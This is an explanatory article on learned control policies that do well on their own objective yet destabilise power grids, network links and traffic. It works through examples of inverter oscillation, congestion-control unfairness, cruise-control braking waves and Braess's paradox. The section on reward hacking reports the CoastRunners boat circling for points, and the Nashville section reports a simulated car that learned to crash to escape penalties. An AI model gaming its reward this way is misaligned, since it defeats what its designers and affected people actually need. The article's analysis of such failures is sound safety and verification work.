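# Learned policies that succeed locally and destabilise the wider system, and how to verify against it

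## What the failure is and how it differs from other failures

A policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. An old thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on if the room is colder than the set temperature and off otherwise. Engineers now use machine learning to obtain policies for harder jobs, such as regulating voltages on a power grid or setting how fast a computer sends data over the internet. A learned policy can do its own job well and still harm the system around it, for example by making voltages swing, jamming a road network, or letting one user of a shared service crowd out the rest. Engineers knew about this problem before they had learned policies, and many of the documented cases involve hand-designed controllers.

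### Basic terms

A learned policy is a rule produced by training instead of by a person. One widely used training method is reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated trial and error, and gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

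The local objective is the quantity designers use to train and score a policy. It covers only the policy's own task or its own part of the system. For a learning thermostat, it might be one household's heating bill plus a penalty for every hour the rooms are cold. A system measure, such as peak demand on the local grid on a winter morning, describes the whole system.

A thermostat works in a closed loop, meaning its actions change what it observes next. Whether a small disturbance dies out or grows in such a loop depends on the gain, which is how strongly the controller reacts to a given deviation. Suppose a room is 1 degree too cold, and every few minutes the controller adds or removes enough heat to change the temperature by the deviation times the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the deviation shrinks to 0.5 degrees, then 0.25. With a gain of 2.5, the controller overshoots every time, and the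 room goes from 1 degree too cold to 1.5 too warm, then 2.25 too cold, then about 3.4 too warm. Each deviation is (1 − gain) times the one before, so this loop is stable, meaning small disturbances die out, only while the gain is between 0 and 2. For networks of controllers, *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) uses a more general definition of stability, which requires the overall size of the response to stay below a fixed multiple of the overall size of the disturbance, plus a constant.

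Controllers that each work well on their own can together cause problems for the wider system. Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University examined data donated by owners of smart thermostats. These thermostats let the house cool at night and warm it again in the morning, a setback that can save each household energy. But the average morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than in earlier estimates, which had not accounted for the setbacks, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. If hundreds of homes set their heating to come on at 6 a.m., demand on the grid peaks at 6.05, about an hour before daylight, according to Industrial News. Zhang told Utility Dive that this is not a problem yet, because few homes have heat pumps. The setback is a programmed schedule, not a learned policy, but training a thermostat on one household's bill and comfort would do nothing to prevent the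 same spike.

### The definition

Take an old policy p₀ and a new one p₁. Let R₀ be the rest of the system as it stood under the old policy, and R₁ the rest of the system once it has responded to the new one. Write L for the local objective and S for the system measure, with higher numbers better for both. The new policy fails in the sense at issue when

L(p₁, R₀) > L(p₀, R₀), but S(p₁, R₁) < S(p₀, R₀),

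or when the system never settles at any R₁ and leaves its stable range. In words: the policy raises its local objective as long as nothing else moves, but once the rest of the system has responded, the whole is worse off or no longer stable. "Response" covers anything that changes because of the policy. It may be drivers who pick other roads or a competing program that slows down, and it may be plain physics, like a voltage that sags.

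The definition of this failure does not require the policy's own score to fall. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines a related concept, the "train-test-deploy gap", as the difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance after others have adapted to it. On their account, the harder an optimiser exploits old patterns, the faster other actors adapt and make those patterns useless, so the optimiser undermines itself. That can happen, but a policy can also keep scoring well after deployment while everyone else does worse, as with the congestion controllers discussed below.

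### Three senses of "destabilise"

Engineers usually call a system unstable when disturbances grow, or at least fail to die out. Hand-designed controllers can cause this as well as learned ones. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, consider a grid operator who steers demand by broadcasting small changes in temperature setting to large numbers of air conditioners and heat pumps. A sudden change sent to every unit at once brings their on/off cycles into step, and total power consumption begins to oscillate. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat this "flash crash" as a feedback loop, though they add that later studies found the programs had contributed to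 the crash without causing it. They do not identify the programs as learned policies.

A system can also settle into a bad state. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and some equilibria are worse for everyone than others. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday night in San Francisco when competing AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants. If no booking system gains by giving up phantom reservations alone, and no restaurant gains by giving up overbooking alone, the arrangement persists without oscillating or escalating. A proof of stability would therefore show only that the bad state lasts.

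The remaining sense is overload, which can spread as a cascade. Suppose three power lines each have a capacity of 100 units and carry 60. If one fails, the other two take over its load and carry 90 each. Now suppose a policy that buys the cheapest electricity raises the flow on all three lines to 70 each. This lowers the bill and keeps every line well within its limit, but if one line fails, the others must carry 105 each, so they fail too. The policy used up the spare capacity that would have stopped the first failure from spreading, although it did not cause that failure.

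Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish bad equilibria, which they call a static notion, from dynamic problems such as feedback loops and chaos. The distinction matters in practice because a defence against one kind may not work against the other.

### What it is not

Reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in its own reward, is the failure most easily confused with this one. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, and the learned policy found a lagoon where the boat could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. This failure didn't depend on anyone responding to the policy, and anyone who watched the boat in its training environment could see it.

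The formal definitions separate these failures less clearly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a 2022 definition, under which a true reward and its stand-in are "hackable" if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the stand-in but strictly lower on the true reward. If the system measure is taken as the true reward, every destabilising policy counts as reward hacking. That usage is fair, but it hides a difference that matters for testing. In the lagoon example, the reward was flawed for the boat's own task. A thermostat that warms the house by half past six, however, does what its owner bought it for, and inspecting that house alone reveals nothing wrong.

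A policy may also fail at its own task because conditions are unfamiliar. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose strategies for an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. A related failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a deployed policy pursues a goal that conflicts with the one its training encoded. These failures are harder to distinguish from destabilising the wider system when deploying the policy creates the unfamiliar conditions. One test is whether the conditions would have been different without the policy. The factory floor already differed from the office before any robot arrived, but the 6.05 peak exists only because of the thermostats.

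Another kind of failure is a harmful side effect without feedback. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) describes a robot that knocks over a vase because the path through it is quicker and the robot's reward covers only the task. The broken vase has no further effects, so ten such robots do ten times the damage. The paper describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on others, and a traffic jam is an externality too. With feedback, however, the marginal cost, which is the extra cost that one more user or action imposes on the whole system, is no longer constant. One more car causes almost no delay to others on an empty road, but on a nearly full one it delays everybody behind it.

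### A hard case: programs that share a network link

Congestion control is a good test of the definition because the same kind of program can fail in either way. A congestion controller sets how fast a computer sends data, based mainly on delays and lost packets. Several streams of data, called flows, usually share one link. Most of the comparisons below involve Cubic, a widely deployed hand-designed controller.

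*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a learned controller whose use of the available bandwidth can suddenly drop and fail to recover. That controller fails at its own task, as does one that loses its own throughput on a lossy link, so neither is an example of the failure described here. A better test of that task would have exposed the problem in both cases.

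Orca is a partly learned controller in which Cubic makes the fast adjustments and a learned model corrects them at longer intervals. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran one Orca flow over an emulated link of 100 megabits per second, then let growing numbers of Cubic flows join it. When the link's buffer was shallow, holding a fifth of the data that the path itself can hold in transit, Orca's throughput came close to 100 times the average of the Cubic flows. Orca was doing very well by its own objective. They suggest a plausible but unproven explanation, which is that a shallow buffer overflows often, Cubic slows down at each loss, and the more aggressive Orca flow dominates the link. With a buffer twenty times larger, Orca took less than the Cubic average, so the failure depends on the policy's surroundings as well as the policy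 itself.

*Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student project that rebuilt the Aurora controller in a simplified simulator, provides a fully learned example. Aurora was trained by reinforcement learning with no other flow present. Alone on a link, it used 93.8% of the capacity, compared with 65.5% for Cubic. When the two shared a link, Aurora averaged 3.03 megabits per second and Cubic 0.32, a ratio of 9.5. That ratio probably overstates the damage, because Cubic lost on average 24% of the throughput it achieved alone on the same links. This suggests that much of the gap exists because Cubic performed poorly on those links even without Aurora.

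Whether these cases count as failures depends on which measure of the system is used. Total throughput doesn't reveal them, because the total is 3.35 megabits whether it is split evenly or nine to one. A measure of fairness, or of the worst-served flow, does. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to name the measure first, preferably before seeing the results.

The failure does not require learning either. Mazilu and colleagues found that BBRv3, which is hand-designed, also dominates Cubic when buffers are small. Learning makes the policy harder to inspect. An engineer can read Cubic's rule and reason about how it will treat competing flows, but a trained network's rule is encoded in thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret that way.

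### Why a good local score says little about the whole

The worry about learned policies rests on a short argument:

1. The test that produced the policy's score held the rest of the system fixed.
2. Deployment changes the rest of the system.
3. The local objective leaves that change out.
4. Therefore, a good local score is weak evidence about the system measure.

The conclusion concerns evidence. It does not follow that the system will suffer, only that the score gives little reason to think it won't.

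Hammond and colleagues write that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. Mazilu and colleagues point out that the published experiments for Aurora and Orca included runs with a single flow on a single path, which show how well a controller captures bandwidth but not how it treats competitors. Trials on live traffic can have the same problem. In an A/B test, engineers give a new version to some users at random and compare them with the others, assuming that the two groups do not affect each other. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) explains why a shared link breaks that assumption. Suppose ten flows get 10 megabits each, and engineers give five of them a more aggressive controller. Those five rise to 15 and the other five drop to 5. The test shows a threefold advantage, yet if all ten switch, each gets 10 or less. The main objection is that some local conditions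 do guarantee stability for the whole network. Saccani and colleagues prove this for neural controllers whose gains satisfy bounds on the coupling between neighbours.

Deployment obviously changes the rest of the system for roads and grids, but the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves this out. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the observation that existing frameworks ignore how a deployed policy may alter the rewards or how the environment changes state. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining on these data changes θ, which shifts the data again. According to Trivedi and colleagues, these shifts happen as people change their habits, organisations revise their rules, and other programs retrain.

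A single small user often has no effect on the wider system, and Trivedi and colleagues concede that weakly capable systems may provoke only small adaptations. But policies are easy to copy, and their effect can change as more users adopt them. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) gives an illustration in which 1% of household appliances avoid the expensive evening hour and thereby lower the peak. A pilot with 1% of households would correctly have been judged a success. In the same illustration, if 10% of appliances behaved this way, they might create a new peak just after the expensive hour ends.

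Aurora's reward is 10 times throughput, minus 1,000 times latency, minus 2,000 times packet loss. Every term describes the policy's own flow. Mbrice and Liu trace the unfairness to this objective, which rewards throughput without accounting for competing flows. In mobile networks, two controllers can each have an objective that leaves out the other's. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes one controller that raises throughput by using more resources and another that saves energy by making fewer resources available. Each is reasonable by its own objective, but together they can degrade the service. Designers can sometimes widen the objective to include the rest of the system, but Saxena and colleagues doubt that anyone can write every bad system state into the function that training optimises.

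### What verification covers

Verification here means gathering evidence about the whole system, which a local score does not provide. The simplest form is a limit check on a single action, such as whether a requested voltage is within the permitted range. A shield is a separate module that blocks or replaces a policy's action when it would break a stated limit. A contingency check tests whether the system would survive the loss of any one component after an action. The three power lines above pass this check at 60 units each and fail it at 70. A stability certificate is a mathematical function or condition that, once checked, proves a closed loop is stable. The proof applies to a model, and Saxena and colleagues note that the real system may behave differently. Independent simulation tests the policy in a model that was not used in its training and does not share the training model's assumptions.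 A runtime monitor checks stated properties while the deployed policy is in use. These properties can be as narrow as "outputs stay within legal bounds" or as broad as an example from Saxena and colleagues, that no task ready to run on a computer should wait more than 100 milliseconds. When a monitor or the policy itself signals trouble, control passes to a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour or controller that engineers understand better.

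## Controllers that are stable alone and unstable together

Two controllers that each settle a disturbance when working alone can make the same disturbance grow when working together. This requires only a physical link, such as a shared power line or a lane of traffic, that carries the effect of one controller's action to the other. Voltage control is the easiest example because two devices and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to produce the failure.

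### Two inverters on one power line

Local power networks normally have to keep every customer's voltage within 5% of its rated value, or between 104.5 and 115.5 volts on a 110-volt supply. Solar panels and electric cars make this harder, because a passing cloud or a car that starts charging can change the voltage faster than older mechanical equipment can respond. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, study faster voltage control using the inverters attached to solar panels and batteries. An inverter converts direct current into the network's alternating current, and it can also regulate the voltage by adjusting its reactive power.

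In an alternating-current network, voltage and current swing many times a second. When they peak together, energy flows from the generator to the customer. When the current peaks before or after the voltage, some of the energy goes out and comes back within each cycle without doing any work. Engineers call this part reactive power. An inverter can raise the voltage nearby by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

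Most of these networks have no real-time communication, so each inverter acts only on the voltage at its own connection point, which engineers call a bus. Write v for the list of deviations from the target voltage, one for each bus, and u(v) for the corrections that the inverters make. In the simplified model that Cui and colleagues use, the voltages at the next step are

v(t+1) = v(t) − X u(v(t)).

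The matrix X is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each inverter's action on each bus. Its diagonal entries give an inverter's effect on its own bus, and the others give its effect on its neighbours. Two houses near the end of the same long line affect each other strongly because they share most of the wire that serves them.

Suppose two such buses have X = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], and each inverter has a gain of 1.5. When an engineer tests the first inverter with the second switched off, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, as in the thermostat example, so the voltage overshoots a little and settles. The second inverter passes the same test.

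When both inverters are on and both buses are 1% too high, each inverter lowers its own bus by 1.5% and its neighbour's by 0.9 × 1.5% = 1.35%. Each bus therefore drops by 2.85% when it needed to drop by about 1%, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.85 = −1.85.

| Step | Error with one inverter on | Error at each bus with both on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | −0.5% | −1.85% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.4% |
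| 3 | −0.13% | −6.3% |

The voltage breaks the 5% limit on the third step, although both inverters are doing exactly what they did in the tests.

The instability comes from an eigenvalue of X. Some patterns of action produce a voltage change with the same pattern, scaled by an eigenvalue. If both inverters push equally in the same direction, each bus moves by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 times the push. If they push equally in opposite directions, their effects nearly cancel and each bus moves by only 0.1 times the push. With a gain of 1.5, an error that both buses share is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1.5 × 1.9 = −1.85 at each step and grows, while an error with opposite signs at the two buses is multiplied by 0.85 and slowly dies out. Testing one inverter alone measures only the diagonal entry of X, which is 1, and so reveals neither eigenvalue.

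Most real disturbances mix the two patterns, which can hide the problem at first. Suppose only the first bus starts 1% too high, with both inverters on. After one step the first bus is at −0.5%, exactly as in the solo test, so an engineer watching only that bus would see nothing wrong. But the second bus, which started on target, is now at −1.35%. The shared part of the error then dominates, and by the fourth step both buses are more than 5% too high.

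The failure also depends on both inverters acting at once. If they took turns, the second would measure the result of the first one's correction before adding its own. A shared error of 1% would become −0.03% at the first bus and 0.18% at the second after each had acted, and later swings would stay small and die out.

A gain of 1.5 overshoots even at a single bus, but a lower gain can also cause instability. A policy trained alone at one bus to remove the error there as fast as possible would learn a gain of 1, which corrects the whole error in a single step. With two of these policies on the line above, each step multiplies a shared error by −0.9, so the voltage swings for a long time before it settles. With a third bus coupled just as strongly to the other two, the factor becomes −1.8 and the swings grow. A cap on the gain prevents this (for the two-bus line it is about 1.05), but engineers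 need to know X to calculate the cap, and testing an inverter alone doesn't provide it.

### Neural voltage controllers trained without stability limits

A neural network's gain can vary with voltage, because its output can follow any curve and its gain at each voltage is the slope of the curve there. If the slope is steep enough around the target voltage, even tiny disturbances grow. One might expect training to avoid such slopes, because it penalises voltage oscillations.

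Cui and colleagues tested this in a simulation of the IEEE 33-bus network, a standard test case in power engineering. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate small neural network for each controlled bus, which responded only to the voltage at that bus. Training aimed to minimise the voltage deviation plus a small penalty for control effort. They trained one set of controllers with no stability requirement and another set built so that the neural networks' slopes could not exceed limits calculated from X.

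The costs levelled off during training, which would normally count as success, but the unconstrained controllers were unstable and produced very large voltage oscillations. Cui and colleagues plot these oscillations without giving their size. They also don't report how many training runs ended this way, so the result shows only that training can produce an unstable set of controllers.

This is more worrying than a failure of isolated testing. The controllers learned together on the coupled network, so training included their neighbours' reactions, yet the training cost still did not reveal the instability. This may be because training scores runs of limited length. An error that grows by 5% at each step is only about 1.6 times as large after ten steps, and a policy can offset that in its average cost by correcting other errors quickly. Cui and colleagues add that most earlier work on learned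 voltage control neglected the stability requirement, and that researchers checked it through simulations.

Even with the stability limits, the neural controllers performed better than the best linear controller. On new starting conditions, the average cost was 0.44 for the best linear controller, 0.38 for neural controllers that all had the same slope limit, and 0.36 for neural controllers with a limit tailored to each bus. This result covers only one network and one cost function, but it is evidence against the idea that designers must accept some instability to benefit from learning.

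A learned controller can also become unstable without any change to what it has learned. In *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022) first calculated the best reactive power settings for many combinations of demand and sunshine. They then trained a neural network for each of five solar generators to predict the best setting from the local voltage. They constrained every learned curve to slope downwards and did not use reinforcement learning.

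Yuan and colleagues ran the learned curves in a simulation of the IEEE 37-bus network, using recorded household demand and solar output. At each step, every generator moved some fraction of the way from its present setting to the one on its curve. With a fraction of one tenth, the settings converged. When the generators moved the whole way at once, with the same curves, network and weather, the settings did not converge within 120 steps. The theory in the paper guarantees convergence for any fraction below about 0.37. Yuan and colleagues note that researchers often recommend rules that move generators the whole way at once, and that an IEEE standard for connecting generators includes such rules.

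With the small step, the curves performed well, coming within 1.2% of the best possible value of an objective that gave one third of the weight to voltage errors and two thirds to power losses. A conventional linear rule came within 8.2%. The simulation used the full power-flow equations, so the oscillation was not a by-product of the simplified model above. However, both studies are simulations, and neither documents a learned controller that destabilised a network with real customers.

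### Braking that grows down a line of cars

Road tests provide evidence of the same kind of coupling in controllers that were not trained. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and keeps a chosen gap behind a slower car. Suppose that in a line of cars using it, the first slows by 6 miles per hour, the second by 7, the third by a little more, and so on. Each car follows the one ahead acceptably, but the cars at the back may have to brake hard.

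Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from one car to the next, and string unstable if some disturbances grow. Unlike the error in the voltage example, which grew over time, these disturbances grow from car to car, even if each car returns to a steady speed afterwards. String instability can produce phantom traffic jams, which appear without an accident or bottleneck and which human drivers also cause.

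Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, use a simple model of how such a car drives:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − τ × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

Here η is the gap when the cars are standing still, and τ is the extra gap the system tries to keep, measured in seconds of driving. The gain k₁ applies to a wrong gap, and k₂ to a difference in speed. Their condition for string stability simplifies to

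½k₁τ² + k₂τ > 1.

Strong reactions and long gaps therefore help. A car that reacts weakly keeps going too fast while the gap closes, and then has to brake harder than the car ahead did. Lowering the gain is not a general fix, because strong reactions caused the problem with the inverters but help with cars. However, the formula leaves out sensor delay, and a car that reacts strongly to old information can also become unstable. Longer gaps reduce the number of cars the road can carry per hour.

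The researchers tested a real system by having a 2015 luxury electric car follow a lead car through 18 runs with different speed patterns, then fitted the model to the recordings. With the fitted values, the left-hand side of the condition is about 0.24 at the closest following setting and 0.47 at the longest, both well short of 1. At the closest setting, the car amplified speed changes that took longer than about 18 seconds per cycle and damped quicker ones. It amplified cycles of about 31 seconds the most, by roughly 15%. That increase is hard to notice in one car, but over ten cars it multiplies the swing by more than four.

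The length of the line also matters. In a simulated braking event at the longest following setting, a line of 15 cars damped the disturbance. In lines of more than about 30 cars, the disturbance began to grow again and eventually exceeded its original size. Anyone who tested only 15 cars would have concluded that the system calmed traffic.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) extended the tests to seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove a fixed schedule of speeds while each test car followed under adaptive cruise control, and satellite positioning tracked both cars. They collected more than 1,200 miles of driving data and fitted a version of the model that includes sensor delay. All seven cars were string unstable at both the closest and the longest following settings.

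The researchers tested the finding for one of the seven with a line of real cars. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 miles per hour, with cruise control at its closest following setting. The lead car then slowed to 44. Each car braked harder than the one ahead of it. The last fell below 25 miles per hour, the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system switched off and returned control to the driver. A dip of 6 miles per hour had grown to 25. If the dip grew by the same proportion at every car, it grew by about 23% each time, and the first follower slowed by about 7.4 miles per hour. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would stay above the cut-off speed.

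These systems were engineered products, not learned policies. It is also unclear whether they made traffic worse, because the failure is defined by comparison with the policy being replaced, here human driving, and the tests did not measure human drivers on the same course. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial cruise control may amplify disturbances less than people do. An unbroken line of identical cars at the closest following setting is also a harsher test than ordinary mixed traffic. The tests do show that a system can follow one car well enough to be sold commercially and still amplify braking down a line of cars.

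### The Nashville trial

Cruise control can also calm traffic. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments on a circular track in which one car with a hand-designed controller damped stop-and-go waves among about 20 human drivers. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea in rush-hour traffic with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee.

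The control system was only partly learned. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes two layers. A central optimisation program combined live traffic data and sent target speeds to the cars. A controller in each car, which could be learned or hand-designed, then decided how to drive. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the learned controller, which ran in Nissan Rogues. It adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's existing adaptive cruise control rather than operating the brakes or accelerator itself, so the manufacturer's safety functions kept working.

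In each training run of the simulations that preceded the trial, a lead car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24, the learned car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers came behind. The first reward covered only the learned car's own energy use and acceleration, and the car learned to crash to avoid further penalties. Designers then widened the reward to penalise gaps that were too small or too large. Crashes continued, and most of the resulting controllers made fuel economy worse. Some saved energy for their own car but did not improve the traffic as a whole.

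For the third version, Jang and colleagues counted the energy use of the learned car and all 24 cars behind it. Fuel economy across the group rose 20% above the baseline, and the learned car's own rose 27%. The researchers also lengthened the time horizon and gave the controller the recent speeds of the car ahead, so counting the other cars' energy use may not explain all of the change. Still, the results suggest that the learned car could help the others without giving up its own savings. The controller still kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for large gaps, and the group's improvement rose to 23%.

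The low-speed version of the final controller improved fuel economy by up to 23% in simulated stop-and-go waves. Slightly more cars got through, and speeds fell by about 2%. But in free-flowing traffic it cut speeds by 28%, so the team used it only below 60 miles per hour and trained a second controller for higher speeds. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found fuel savings of more than 15% in simulation with learned controllers in only 4% of the cars. They measured this saving on recordings with many stop-and-go waves, where there is the most fuel to save.

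The road trial produced less evidence than its size suggests. On Monday the cars ran ordinary adaptive cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. More than 80 cars ran the learned controller on Wednesday, but the server for the central program went offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day the full 100 cars ran the learned controller with no recorded problems.

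Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras tracked the traffic, producing about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Those close behind drove more slowly, varied their speed less and burned fuel at a lower rate than those farther back. For Friday, the researchers also calculated the spread of speeds and accelerations in the slower traffic. It was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car (10.23) than between 300 and 600 metres (14.40).

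These results suggest that the controlled cars smoothed the traffic, but do not prove it. Jang and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and point out that nobody can know how the traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and that traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. The fuel result is also uncertain because it estimates fuel used per unit of time, not per mile, and slower cars generally burn less fuel per second even without smoothing. Traffic close behind the controlled cars was slower, so some of the apparent saving may come from speed alone.

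The data at least show no sign that the controlled cars amplified waves as the commercial systems did. Smoothing also does not seem to require a learned controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same trial, a single car with a hand-designed controller in one of the road's four lanes reduced the speed oscillations of the traffic around it.

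## Learned policies competing for shared roads and other limited capacity

If all drivers pick the fastest route given what the others are doing, traffic can settle into a steady pattern in which every trip takes longer than it needs to. Training a policy to minimise one car's travel time pushes traffic towards the same pattern, so better learning alone does not remove the problem.

### Braess's paradox

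The standard example goes back to the mathematician Dietrich Braess. Each morning 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching.

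The city then opens a shortcut that takes no time to drive and connects the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. The first driver to use it gets through in 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, 25 fewer than before. Other drivers follow, because a narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, and the wide road takes 45. Everyone ends up driving both narrow roads, and each trip takes 80 minutes. Nobody returns to an old route, because it would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. A routing policy tested on one car would show a 25-minute improvement, but if every driver used it, each trip would take 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened.

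The shortcut would do no harm if drivers also counted the delay they cause others. A driver who joins x cars on a narrow road spends x/100 minutes there and slows each of the other cars by 1/100 of a minute, which adds another x/100 minutes in total. Drivers who count both prefer the narrow road only while 2x/100 is below 45, or fewer than 2,250 cars. Each narrow road carries exactly that number when 500 drivers take the shortcut and the other 3,500 split evenly between the old routes. The 500 need 45 minutes and the rest need 67.5, for an average of about 64.7.

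That is the best possible average, but it is barely better than having no shortcut, and 3,500 drivers take 2.5 minutes longer than they did before the city opened it. Self-interested drivers would not keep to this pattern, because any one of those 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by switching to the shortcut.

The paradox can occur even when the shortcut has a cost of its own and only some travellers use it. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example with six travellers. After the shortcut is added, two travellers end up on each of three paths, and the cost of every trip rises from 83 to 92.

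### Twenty-two drivers and two routes

In Braess's example, each driver finds the best route given the routes the others take. When several policies learn at once, they may not manage even that. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 22 drivers who make the same simulated commute every day. Each can take a short route that has to give way at a junction or a longer one that has priority.

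This small network has two equilibria. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if all 22 drivers take the short route and 65.9 seconds if they all take the longer one. The second is an equilibrium because a driver who switched alone would have to wait for the stream of cars with priority. The simulated human drivers spent 200 days learning from their own travel times and settled into one of these equilibria. The researchers then replaced some of them with cars that chose routes by reinforcement learning. Each car's inputs were its departure time and the number of earlier drivers who had taken each route, and its reward was the negative of its own travel time.

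A single learning car caused no trouble. All three algorithms tested soon learned to do what everyone else was doing, and the training barely affected the human drivers.

The experiment with ten learning cars compared seven algorithms over about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years of daily commuting. Three of them (IPPO, IQL and ISAC) train each car separately and treat the other cars as part of the environment. The other four share information between cars during training, but each car decides alone afterwards. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training, in runs that began with everyone on the short route. The last column covers runs in which the human drivers also changed their routes.

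| Algorithm | Ten learning cars | Twelve human drivers | All 22 | All 22, if humans also switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| QMIX | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| VDN | 69.1 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| IQL | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| MASAC | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| ISAC | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 68.1 |

Only MAPPO and IPPO found the short route reliably, and they needed about 6,000 days. The other five algorithms never settled, and their cars kept splitting roughly evenly between the two routes. That was worse for everyone than having all 22 cars on the longer route.

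When the runs began with every car on the longer route, MAPPO and IPPO settled back on that route after about 1,000 days. The average travel time stayed at 65.9 seconds, about 13 seconds longer than necessary. No car could gain by switching routes alone, so successful learning preserved the bad equilibrium.

Psarou and colleagues also varied the number of learning cars. Failures first appeared with three to five learning cars, and ISAC and IQL were already failing with four. As the number rose, the share of cars that learned the best route fell towards the level expected from random choice.

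Perhaps the most worrying results are in the last column of the table, where each human driver switched routes with a probability of 10% to model people reacting to disrupted traffic. MAPPO and IPPO still converged, but on the slower route, and the human drivers' average trip rose to 78.0 seconds with MAPPO and 74.1 seconds with IPPO. Random switching only crudely approximates how people choose routes, so these figures mainly show that the good equilibrium is easy to lose.

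This failure differs from Braess's paradox because the short route was best both for each car and for the whole system, so nobody's interests conflicted. The learning cars did poorly on their own objective. Anyone who trained ten of them together would have seen this in their scores, but a pilot with one car would not have revealed it.

Over the whole of the long training run, the average human driver lost about 12 hours of travel time with MAPPO, 13 with IPPO and 33 to 36 with the other algorithms. These losses are harmless in a simulator, but Psarou and colleagues argue that cars would have to do part of their learning on real streets, because no traffic simulator is yet accurate enough to replace it.

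### Larger networks

Studies of real street layouts find smaller effects, not all of them harmful. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, each with three possible routes. After 1,000 days, 377 of the drivers switched to autonomous cars, each of which learned to choose routes with its own neural network. The cars trained for 3,000 days while the human drivers kept their habits, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000 days.

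When the reward was the car's own travel time, the learning cars cut their travel times by 4.57% by filling the best routes, and some human drivers moved to the slowest one. Human travel times rose by 0.70%, while the average over all drivers fell by 0.96%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the increase for human drivers varied a good deal with where people were going.

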